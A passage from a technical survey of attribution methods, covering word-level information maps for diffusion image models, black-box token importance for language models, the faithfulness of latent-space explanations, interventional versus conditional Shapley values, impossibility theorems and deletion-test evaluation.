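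A low score for a word correctly predicted that removing it would change the image little. In one photograph of a woman in a hospital, the word "bed" had a low score, and removing it had no effect because the rest of the caption already implied a bed. The attention map can still highlight the bed even then. High scores predicted less reliably where the image would change, because generation takes many steps and a small difference in an early step can alter the whole picture.

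### Words that share information

The method divides a word's information among pixels but does not divide credit among words. If a caption contains both "turboprop" and "jet", each word adds little once the other is present, so both may score near zero. Scoring each word on its own, against an empty prompt, may instead give both words high scores for the same pixels.

Kong and colleagues measured how often this matters by comparing the two kinds of score. The correlation between them was 0.89 for nouns. For verbs, adjectives, prepositions and other abstract words, it was 0.17, and most scores were close to zero once the rest of the caption was present. Shapley values could divide the credit among the words, but the number of captions to test would double with each added word.

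Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, separate the shared information instead. They use partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two words give about a pixel into four parts:

$$i_{12} = r + u_1 + u_2 + s$$

The redundancy $r$ is information that both words provide. The unique parts, $u_1 = i_1 - r$ and $u_2 = i_2 - r$, are information that only the first or only the second word provides. The synergy $s$ is information that appears only when the words occur together. In "he swung a baseball bat", "baseball" indicates that "bat" does not mean the animal, and the synergy map is bright. In one failure, the model drew an animal when the prompt used "mole" for a spy among coworkers, and the synergy between "mole" and "coworker" was low.

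Everything depends on how one calculates the redundancy. Zawar and colleagues use the formula

$$r = \min(h_1, h_2) - \min(h_1 - i_1,\; h_2 - i_2)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the negative log-probabilities of the two words according to BERT, a language model. If word 1 is the more probable, this simplifies to

$$r = \max\big(i_1,\; i_2 - (h_2 - h_1)\big)$$

The redundancy is therefore at least the information in the more probable word, even if the other word provides none. For example, if $h_1 = 6$, $h_2 = 8$, $i_1 = 0.05$ and $i_2 = 0$, the formula gives $r = 0.05$ although the words share no information, and the unique information of the second word is −0.05.

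Differences in word probability can also outweigh the information at a pixel. The colour scale of Kong and colleagues' maps ends at 0.15 bits per pixel. If scores stay in that range and one word is at least 11% more probable than the other, the redundancy map is the same as the more probable word's information map. Unless the calculation rescales these quantities first, a bright redundancy map is weak evidence that two words overlap.

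Zawar and colleagues also equate the standard and orthogonal estimates for a single image, although the two estimates agree only on average, as the worked pixel shows. With the orthogonal estimate, a word can never count as misleading, but the theory behind the redundancy formula distinguishes informative from misleading contributions.

### Redundancy as a test for missing objects and bias

Image generators sometimes draw only one of two similar things in a prompt, or merge them. Zawar and colleagues find high redundancy in such cases, such as when a "cat" and an "elephant" share one body. They illustrate the use of redundancy with two prompt edits. An image for "cow" and "giraffe" showed a giraffe with a cow-like face, and removing "cow" changed little. In a prompt containing "laptop" and "mouse", removing "laptop" changed the image drastically, but removing "mouse" had little effect. The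 single-word information maps and the attention maps were misleadingly bright for "mouse".

Zawar and colleagues also look for stereotypes by pairing 188 occupations with "male" and "female". The redundancy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, was 0.605 for "plumber" with "male" and 0.038 with "female". For "babysitter", the values were 0.240 and 0.531. The averages over all occupations were 0.286 for "male" and 0.194 for "female", from which they infer a bias against generating women in any occupation.

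The redundancy does not directly measure how often the model draws a woman when the prompt says only "plumber", because every prompt named the gender. Generating many images from that prompt and counting the women would measure this, and could be done through a public interface. Zawar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to closed models.

### Applying the method to newer image models

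Both groups ran their main experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Many newer image generators learn by flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, as in the rectified flow described earlier. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) cautions that the error in this velocity is not measured in nats. The relationship it reports between informative captions and lower error is an empirical fit that depends on the model, the captions and the training budget.

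Substituting velocity errors directly into Kong and colleagues' formula would therefore give the wrong units. For a rectified flow, the correct conversion is simple. The noisy image is $x_t = (1-t)\,n + t\,y$, with noise $n$ and image $y$, and the velocity is $y - n$. The network's velocity $\hat v$ implies the noise $x_t - t\hat v$, so the error in the noise is $t$ times the error in the velocity. The log signal-to-noise ratio is $\alpha = 2\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, and changing variables in the integral gives

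$$\sum_j i^{s}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{t}{1-t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|v-\hat v^{-}\big\|^2-\big\|v-\hat v^{+}\big\|^2\Big]\,dt$$

This is still a sum over pixels that needs no gradients. However, the weight grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, where the image is almost clean, so small errors there may greatly affect the scores. The formula also still assumes a perfect network. It is still unclear whether the resulting maps predict the effect of editing a prompt as well as they did for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

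### Why interpolation does not carry over to text

A hosted language model accepts only sequences of tokens, which are words and pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies a tenth of the way from "Seattle" to "Palm Coast". Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a vector of numbers, and Integrated Gradients can interpolate between embeddings. Miglani and colleagues apply it to language models this way, adding up the values for each embedding to get one score per token. But a public interface does not normally accept embeddings, so users cannot submit the interpolated ones.

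A generative model of text would not solve the problem. Decoding the latent codes between two prompts would produce a series of whole sentences, and several words might change from one to the next. The user would again have to divide one change in output among those words. Smaller steps in the latent space would not help, because a sentence cannot change by less than one token.

The simplest gradient-free alternative is to remove or replace one part of the prompt and record the drop in output:

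$$\phi_i = f(\text{prompt}) - f(\text{prompt without part } i)$$

Here $f$ is usually the log-probability of a chosen continuation. This is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the effect of one prompt word on $f$ can be divided among the output words, much as denoising error can be divided among pixels. An interface that returns only text does not provide these log-probabilities.

Removing a single token can produce an unnatural prompt. In Miglani and colleagues' example, removing "Palm" from "Palm Coast, FL" leaves "Coast, FL". They recommend replacing the whole name with another city, and treating closely linked details, such as a person's name and pronoun, as one feature. Removing one part at a time also misses interactions between parts, which they handle with Shapley values.

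In one test, a language model had to classify a clearly positive film review, given four labelled reviews as examples. All four examples lowered the model's confidence in "Positive". The largest reduction, 0.275, came from "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which was labelled positive. A user who assumed that relevant examples must raise the model's confidence would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

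### Replacing tokens and resampling the answers

If the interface returns only text, the user has to compare answers, and a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, handle this by sampling many answers. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, replaces tokens with similar ones and does not delete any:

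1. Sample a set of answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with one of its nearest neighbours in a separate embedding space, and sample a new set of answers.
3. Convert every answer to an embedding, so that two answers with the same meaning count as similar even if the wording differs.
4. Compare the two sets, and average the result over several neighbours.

The comparison uses the energy distance, $2A - B - C$. $A$ is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the altered prompt, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances between answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers to the original prompt differ by 0.10 on average, answers to the altered prompt differ by 0.12, and answers to different prompts differ by 0.25. The score is $0.50 - 0.10 - 0.12 = 0.28$. If answers to different prompts differed by 0.11, the score would be zero, because the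 replacement would have added nothing to the usual variation.

The method needs neither gradients nor log-probabilities, so black-box access is enough. But it can take many queries. A prompt of 20 different tokens, with five neighbours for each and 30 answers per version, takes 3,030 queries.

Rauba and colleagues show how the scores could help an auditor. In one request for legal advice, the model's answer was sensitive to a person's name that should have been irrelevant. The scores have no sign, though, so they do not show whether a token made a particular answer more or less likely. They also depend on which replacements are used. If the nearest neighbour of "theft" is "robbery", "theft" may get a low score even though deleting it would change the advice completely. Rauba and colleagues also average p-values over neighbours, but the average is not generally a valid p-value, so its significance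 is hard to interpret.

### Language models that use diffusion

Masked diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) score the prompt's tokens at each step. Their method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), is not gradient-free.

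DLIG records the network's activations at a chosen step and layer, once with the prompt and once with the prompt masked. It then applies Integrated Gradients to the log-probability of the tokens generated so far, using the masked activations as the baseline and the unmasked ones as the input. The scores therefore add up to the effect of the whole prompt. Integrated Gradients can interpolate between the two sets of activations because they are continuous, but the user must be able to read them, replace them and backpropagate through the layers above.

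Aswal and Hudelot tested DLIG on one model with 355 million parameters. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, the model was right 90.8% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 36.4% when it was "no". The attribution was centred just above layer 7 of 24 for both answers, so the bias towards "yes" did not seem to come from the model using different depths of the network. In a reasoning task, the scores were concentrated on the facts that led to the correct answer, even when the model chose the wrong one. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model found the right facts but used them badly.

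They treat gradient-based findings as hypotheses to confirm by intervening in the network, because a gradient shows sensitivity but does not identify the mechanism. A gradient-free check would mask one prompt token at a time and compare the log-probabilities at each step. This check uses only forward passes, but it requires the partly filled text and the probabilities at every step, so it cannot be run through an interface that returns only finished text.

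## When the scores are faithful to the model

Attribution scores are faithful if they reflect what the explained model actually computes. A map can look convincing without being faithful, so a user needs other ways to check it. For methods that move through a latent space, faithfulness depends on four conditions:

- The generator reproduces every detail of the input that affects the model's output.
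- The numerical estimate has converged.
- The features vary separately across the images that the user queries.
- The scores contain the information needed to answer the user's question.

### The reconstruction gap

A latent path usually ends at the reconstruction, $G(E(x))$, instead of the input, $x$. The difference between the model's outputs on the two is the reconstruction gap. Suppose a classifier returns 0.92 for the fireboat photograph, 0.80 for its reconstruction and 0.05 for the baseline. The output rises by 0.87 from the baseline to the photograph, but by only 0.75 along the path. The scores do not account for the remaining 0.12.

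The usual completeness check does not reveal the gap, because the scores correctly add up to 0.75, the difference between the two ends of the decoded path. To find it, the user has to query the model once more, on the original photograph. A baseline that has passed through the encoder and generator needs the same check.

The gap can be much larger when the classifier relies on fine noise that the generator smooths away. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, and the machine leaves a faint grain in the images. A classifier may learn to recognise the grain instead of the disease. It might then return 0.92 for an X-ray and only 0.10 for the reconstruction, so the path would cover 0.05 of the 0.87. Software often gives the highest score in each map the brightest colour, so this map could look as clear as any other, even though it would highlight the patient's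 anatomy, which the classifier barely uses.

Even when the gap is small, the generator may have lost something the classifier uses. Suppose either the grain or a shadow on the lung is enough for a high output. The reconstruction loses the grain and keeps the shadow, so the output stays at 0.92 and the scores attribute it entirely to the shadow. To check for this, a user can calculate the residual, $x - G(E(x))$, add it to the reconstruction of a healthy patient's X-ray and query the classifier. If the output rises, the classifier responds to something the generator leaves out.

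MA-GIG closes the gap by ending its path at the original image. The scores can then add up to the full 0.87, but the user still has to divide the last 0.12 among the pixels, which requires gradients or estimates of them. A simpler option is to report the gap next to the map as an unexplained remainder.

Some researchers avoid the gap by training the classifier on images from the generator. Zaher and colleagues did this for Manifold Integrated Gradients, and Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) did it on six image datasets in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. Neither experiment shows how large the gap is for an ordinary classifier.

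Bordt and colleagues split each attribution map into a part tangent to the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. People in a user study judged the tangent parts to be more structured, but the researchers point out that the tangent part always looks structured, even when the attribution is random. A method that uses only latent queries finds only tangent directions, so its maps will tend to look structured whatever the classifier does.

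They also found that more of the classifier's gradient was tangent to the manifold than expected by chance, but that good accuracy on new images did not guarantee close alignment. An accurate classifier can therefore have a large gradient component perpendicular to the manifold, which latent queries miss.

### Steps, curvature and sampling noise

For a line integral with true gradients, checking completeness shows whether the steps are small enough. Methods that divide up the observed output changes satisfy completeness at any step size, so the user can instead double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

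The number of steps needed depends on how sharply the output curves. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider adding a ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to a network's loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope changes by up to 1.

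Suppose a model's output contains this ripple and the feature $x$ moves from 0 to 1. The ripple adds only 0.0008 to the exact score of $x$. But if we add up the gradients at 20 evenly spaced points, starting at 0, the ripple contributes −0.14, because the points are about eight ripples apart. Output differences are more robust here, because the ripple can change the slope measured between two points 0.05 apart by at most 0.04. A gradient-free estimate can therefore be more accurate than a coarse sum of true gradients.

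Random queries add sampling noise. The user can split the queries in half and calculate a map from each half. If the two maps rank the pixels differently, the ranking is mostly noise. Halving the error takes four times as many queries.

A correct total is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because the total can converge long before the individual scores do. For a linear model with 150,528 pixel values, whose gradient points along a straight path, the likelihood-ratio estimator typically gets the total right to within about 2% with 5,000 mirrored pairs of queries. The typical error in the gradient estimate is still 5.5 times the length of the gradient, so the individual scores are useless.

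The user can also measure the bias that noisy queries cause when the output curves. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output differs from the output at $x$ by approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret use this relation to estimate the sum of second derivatives from outputs alone. A user of GEEX can make the same comparison at both ends of the path to see how far the noise shifts the total. Reducing $\sigma$ lowers the bias but makes the comparison less precise. Srinivas and Fleuret show that, for a quadratic function, estimating the sum from outputs adds variance of up to $4\|\nabla f\|^2/\sigma^2$, a bound that quadruples when $\sigma$ is halved.

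### Credit for features the model ignores

Suppose $f(x) = x_1$ and all realistic data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, as might happen if the features were the brightness of two neighbouring pixels that always match. The true gradient is $(1, 0)$, because the model ignores $x_2$.

Latent queries can only raise or lower both features together. Projecting the gradient onto the line gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so the ignored feature gets half of the credit. FreeMCG's theorems concern a gradient multiplied by the covariance of the neighbours, and this also gives the features equal credit. If each feature has variance $s^2$ among the neighbours, then

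$$\begin{pmatrix} s^2 & s^2 \\ s^2 & s^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} s^2 \\ s^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

An exact line integral from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ with the true gradient gives

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 1\cdot 1\,dt = 1, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 0\cdot 1\,dt = 0$$

The path stays on the same line, so the error in the other scores comes from the gradient estimate. More queries on the line cannot correct this error, because the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ all return the same outputs there.

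Features that are correlated but not identical cause a milder problem. Suppose the model uses only $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. The covariance score for $x_2$ is then 90% of the score for $x_1$. A linear fit can recover the correct answer, $(1, 0)$, but it amplifies noise in the outputs. Its coefficients have about 5 times the variance they would have with uncorrelated features, and about 50 times if the correlation is 0.99.

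The user can measure these correlations in the decoded images without querying $f$. If two regions always change together, treating them as one feature is safer. In the example, the pair gets a score of 1, which is correct for all three models.

Correlated features also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not a sum of scores. The proof requires the Rashomon property, meaning that different models can fit the data about equally well.

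### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether giving credit to $x_2$ is a mistake. The debate mostly concerns Shapley values, which require the model's output when only some features, $S$, have their actual values. There are two common ways to fill in the rest:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

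The interventional version takes the other features from random examples, even if the combination is unrealistic. The conditional version uses only values that occur with $x_S$ in the data. For $f = x_1$ on the line, with an average of 0 and an input of $(1,1)$, the interventional scores are $(1, 0)$. The conditional scores are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, because knowing $x_2 = 1$ is enough to predict $x_1 = 1$. The projected gradient gives the same scores as the conditional version.

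Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that which of the two an explanation should be true to depends on its purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change, so the explanation should be true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on loan data and set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional scores. This result is almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression a feature's interventional score is the drop in log odds when that feature is set to its average.

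Chen and colleagues' example of when scores should be faithful to the data instead is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. The scientist cares about the biology and uses the model only as a tool. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and leave out the others. The conditional scores found more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across each group. However, interventional scores worked about as well with a model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

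Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict mortality without using body mass index. Body mass index still had a nonzero conditional score because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. Such scores would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses, but they can also reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the strongest case for conditional scores. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional score for sex fell to zero in the adjusted version, while the conditional scores were similar for both. An auditor relying on interventional scores could conclude that the bias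 had gone, even though the decisions had barely changed.

In another test, Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features that normally agree, but in outliers the first five differ from the rest. A detector identified every outlier correctly. The interventional scores failed to rank those five features highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds when there was more. Conditional scores made far fewer errors. The interventional method had mixed features from different examples, which created new outliers. But the test measures how well scores explain why a point is unusual in the data, which favours the conditional approach. The interventional scores correctly describe how the detector responds to the mixed examples.

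The conditional approach also has weaknesses. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the conditional expectations the approach requires are hard to estimate. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) shows that one can manipulate conditional scores, too, by changing the model only where data are rare. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which a feature also gets credit for its effects on other features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of approach "a source of controversy".

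Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in features as the interventional version does, but discards combinations that fall outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$ around the data:

$$v_{\text{man}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X\in\mathcal{Z}\big]$$

The $do$ notation means that the user sets these features directly and does not merely observe them. In a test with two features that had a correlation of 0.85, the model used only $x_1$. Taufiq and colleagues counted how often the ignored feature got the larger score, then changed the model outside a region containing 99.9% of the data and counted again:

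| Scores | Original model | Model changed outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | More than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

With conditional scores, the ignored feature came first for more than 30% of points in the original model.

The compromise is less useful for images. Taufiq and colleagues prove that a feature the model ignores scores zero if the region is a box, so that each feature can vary independently of the others. They also find that accuracy falls when the data manifold is thin compared with the full space, as it is for photographs. In the example with $x_1 = x_2$, ManifoldShap is undefined if the region is the line itself, because random combinations almost never fall on it. If the region is a narrow band around the line, the scores approach $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

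Methods that use a latent space can be true to the model or true to the data. A method that follows a latent path but uses true gradients is true to the model, because those gradients include directions that the generator never follows. Projected gradients and FreeMCG are closer to being true to the data. Realistic queries therefore restrict an explanation to what the model does on realistic data, without making it more faithful to the model.

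Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent factors. Users could then change one factor at a time without creating unrealistic inputs, and the two kinds of Shapley value would be equal. A generator's latent factors might work, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train theirs to be independent. But entangled factors would still mislead the user, and the scores would describe factors instead of pixels.

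### Gradients and the implicit density model

Even the true gradient may not show how a classifier tells classes apart. A classifier converts its logits to probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla g$ to the gradient of every logit.

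Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits $2x_1$ and 0. Adding $5x_2$ to both gives $2x_1 + 5x_2$ and $5x_2$. The probabilities still depend only on $x_1$, but the gradient of the first logit changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 5)$. An attribution of that logit would give most of the credit to $x_2$, which has no effect on the decision. Gradient-free methods have the same problem if they explain a single logit, as StylEx's AttFind does. Explaining a probability or log-probability avoids the problem. FreeMCG also avoids it, because its class weights add up to zero.

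If a network's logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often outline recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit density model, which describes how typical an image is of each class. They treat the exponential of a logit as proportional to the joint probability density of the image and the class. If all classes are equally likely, then

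$$\nabla_x f_i(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid \text{class } i)$$

where $f_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The gradient then points towards images that are more typical of the class. A map that highlights the fireboat's hull may reflect what fireboats look like, even if the classifier uses only the jets to distinguish them from other boats.

To test this idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. One version had an extra training objective that moved its implicit density closer to the data, and another had an objective that moved it further away. A separate classifier recognised 73% of the images generated from the closer version, 59% of those from the ordinary network and 16% of those from the more distant version. The closer version also had clearer gradient maps. In a test that removed pixels, its gradients identified the pixels that were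 unimportant to the ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did.

That result is hard to explain if a gradient map reflects only the network it comes from. The density model may be only part of the explanation, and smoother gradients another part, because penalising large gradients without any density objective raised the recognition rate to 80% and also gave clear maps. Whatever the cause, agreement between a latent-space map and a gradient map is weak evidence that either is faithful, because both may reflect the appearance of the class.

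### The impossibility theorems

Accurate scores may still be unable to answer the user's question. Bilodeau and colleagues consider questions about changing one feature near the input, such as whether raising it would raise the output. Their impossibility theorems apply to scores with two properties:

- Complete scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
- Linear scores treat features separately when the model does. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

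This is a narrower use of "linear" than the earlier condition about weighted sums of models.

The theorems also need two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the interval the question is about. Second, for any behaviour inside that interval, the set of possible models must include ones that continue outside it as two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second assumption.

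Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the input is compatible with any score for the feature. Suppose two models each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, while the second's rises from 0 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.5. Completeness gives the feature a score of 0.5 in both models, but raising it slightly above 1 may increase the first model's output and decrease the second's.

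It follows that no test based only on the scores can reliably distinguish two such behaviours. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with one behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest among models with the other. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both. This is a worst-case result, since it must hold for every model in the set, but Bilodeau and colleagues also show that failures can be common. With a suitable baseline and $a$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of models in the simple family $ax^n - x$.

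The theorems do not contradict the exact line integral's result for $f = x_1$. The integral always gives a score of zero to a feature the model ignores, but a feature the model uses can also score zero if its effects along the path cancel out.

### Which methods the theorems cover

The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear:

| Method | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Exact line integral with true gradients | Yes | Yes |
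| Shapley values for latent factors | Yes | Yes |
| GEEX, with fixed, independent noise | No | Yes, on average |
| Line integral with projected gradients | Yes | No |
| BB-LIG | No | No |
| FreeMCG | No | No |

The line integral is faithful to the model for any latent path with a fixed baseline, provided that the path begins and ends at the actual images. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's integral is the change in its own function, regardless of the path. For Shapley values, the theorems concern changes to latent factors, and the combination of model and generator must be rich enough.

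Projected gradients, FreeMCG and BB-LIG can give credit to features that the model ignores, so they fail the linearity condition. The theorems therefore do not cover them, but this does not make them more reliable.

The theorems also don't cover the plain gradient, for a better reason. It has no baseline, so the model's behaviour far from the input cannot affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish a model that is locally sensitive to a feature from one that is not, if the change in the feature is small enough. An accurate estimate of the gradient from queries would have the same advantage. For larger changes, the gradient may fail too.

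The researchers tested several methods on five tables of data and three sets of small images, using ten trained networks for each. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image results are less conclusive because each test concerned a single pixel, which few users would ask about, and because the researchers ran IG with only 20 steps.

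The alternative is to query the model to answer the user's specific question. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% of its range can change the output by at least 0.01. If the output cannot change faster than the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives a sensitivity of $1 - 0.6^n$ after $n$ random queries, so five queries detect the effect with a probability of at least 92%, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and ten features require about 20,000.

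A generator can make this approach practical for images because changing one latent factor can change many pixels at once. A user can test whether the classifier needs the jets of water by gradually removing them from the fireboat photograph, querying the classifier on each version, and repeating the test with photographs of other fireboats. The result would be unreliable if removing the jets also changed other features of the image.

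## Comparison with gradient-based methods

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by running them on the same images and classifier, then scoring the resulting maps with standard tests. None of these tests measures faithfulness directly, because nobody knows the correct attributions for a classifier trained on photographs. Each test measures a property that faithful maps tend to have but that unfaithful maps may also have.

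### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes pixels in order of score, highest first, and queries the classifier after each removal. If the ranking is good, the classifier's output should fall quickly.

Suppose a classifier returns 0.90 for the fireboat photograph, which we divide into four regions. Map A ranks the regions jets, hull, harbour, sky, while Map B ranks them harbour, jets, hull, sky.

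| Regions removed | Output with map A | Output with map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The average output over the four removals is 0.19 for map A and 0.31 for map B, so map A does better. Cai and Wunder use a normalised version of this average to evaluate GEEX, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

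$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(1 - \frac{f(x^{(i)})}{f(x)}\right)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the image after $i$ removals, and $l$ is the total number of removals. Map A scores 0.79 and map B scores 0.65, where higher is better.

An insertion test instead starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scoring regions first. Suppose that with map A the output is 0.50 with only the jets visible, 0.75 with the jets and hull, 0.85 with the jets, hull and harbour, and 0.90 with the whole photograph. The average is 0.75. With map B, the output might be 0.10 with only the harbour visible and 0.60 with the harbour and jets. The last two outputs are the same as for map A, so the average is 0.61.

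Both tests use only the order of the scores, so a method whose scores have the wrong size can still do well if it ranks the pixels correctly. For example, map A would produce the same curve if we multiplied the score of the jets by 100.

Redundant features cause another problem. If either the jets or the hull is enough for a high output, removing the jets first will barely change the output. The deletion curve will then start flat, even if the map correctly ranks both regions at the top.

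### What replaces the deleted pixels

A deleted pixel needs a new value, and this choice can change the ranking of the methods. Cai and Wunder ran their deletion test on ImageNet photographs with two kinds of fill. One took the pixel from a blurred copy of the photograph, and the other drew a random value from a Gaussian distribution. These are the AOPC values for the classifier InceptionV3:

| Fill | SmoothGrad | IG | LIME | RISE | GEEX | Random order |
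|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred copy | 0.378 | 0.881 | 0.693 | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.400 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.743 |

SmoothGrad is a white-box method that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. RISE is a black-box method that hides random areas of the image and records the model's outputs. SmoothGrad did worse than removing pixels at random when the removed pixels were filled with a blurred image, but it came close to the other methods when the fill was noise. LIME and RISE also swapped ranks between the two fills.

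Cai and Wunder attribute SmoothGrad's low score to saturation, meaning that the output is nearly flat around the input. But saturation would not explain why SmoothGrad did so much better with the other fill, and the baseline may be a larger factor. IG and GEEX both used the blurred copy as their baseline, so they multiply each gradient by the difference between a pixel and its blurred value. Where deletion leaves a pixel almost unchanged, that difference is close to zero, so IG and GEEX give the pixel a score near zero regardless of the classifier. SmoothGrad does not multiply by this difference. A map of the differences alone would be a useful control and requires no queries.

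With the noise fill, removing pixels in random order already scores 0.743, probably because scattered noise soon makes any photograph hard to recognise. This leaves less room for a good method to improve on random order, and IG's lead over GEEX shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01.

The shape of the deleted area can also reveal what was deleted. If a test cuts out a fireboat along its outline and fills the hole with grey, the silhouette still looks like a boat. The ROAD test, which Kim and colleagues use for FreeMCG, reduces this problem by calculating the missing pixels from their neighbours and adding a little noise.

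A generative model can fill holes in an image more realistically than blur, noise or grey. In 2020, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced these fills with a generative inpainter in three attribution methods. They reported that the images were more plausible and the attribution maps were less sensitive to the methods' settings.

However, a generative fill can favour methods that use a similar generator. Suppose the test deletes the jets, and the inpainter uses the rest of the fireboat to fill the gap with new ones. The output stays at 0.90, so the jets appear unimportant. A method that samples neighbours from a similar generator may make the same mistake. If every neighbour has the same jets in the same place, the covariance between those pixels and the output is close to zero. The map would then do well on the test even if the classifier used only the jets.

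Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with several unrelated fills and including a random order each time. FreeMCG's published results do not have this problem, because ROAD does not use a generator to fill in pixels.

### Overlap with objects

Localisation tests compare an attribution map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. One measure is the share of the attribution that falls inside the outline. Another, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel is inside. Kong and colleagues use intersection over union, which measures how closely the outlined area overlaps with a thresholded map.

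These tests measure agreement with human expectations. A faithful map scores badly if the classifier relies on something outside the object, such as the aeroplane's vapour trail mentioned earlier. Cai and Wunder similarly argue that people asked to rate maps may reject a correct explanation of a faulty model.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows how the pointing game can mislead. It compares attribution methods on 565 photographs, with the vision transformer ViT-B/16 as the classifier. KernelSHAP, a black-box method that estimates Shapley values for regions of the image, had the highest hit rate, 96.1%. But KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a region the same score, so it got a hit if any part of its top region touched the object. When the test drew one pixel at random from that region, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

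A method's settings can also improve localisation at the expense of faithfulness. The paper's method, the Routing Game, has a temperature that controls how narrowly credit spreads through the network. In its best setting for localisation, 71.1% of the attribution fell inside the object, more than for any competing method, but several gradient-based methods did better in a deletion test.

### Stability and randomised weights

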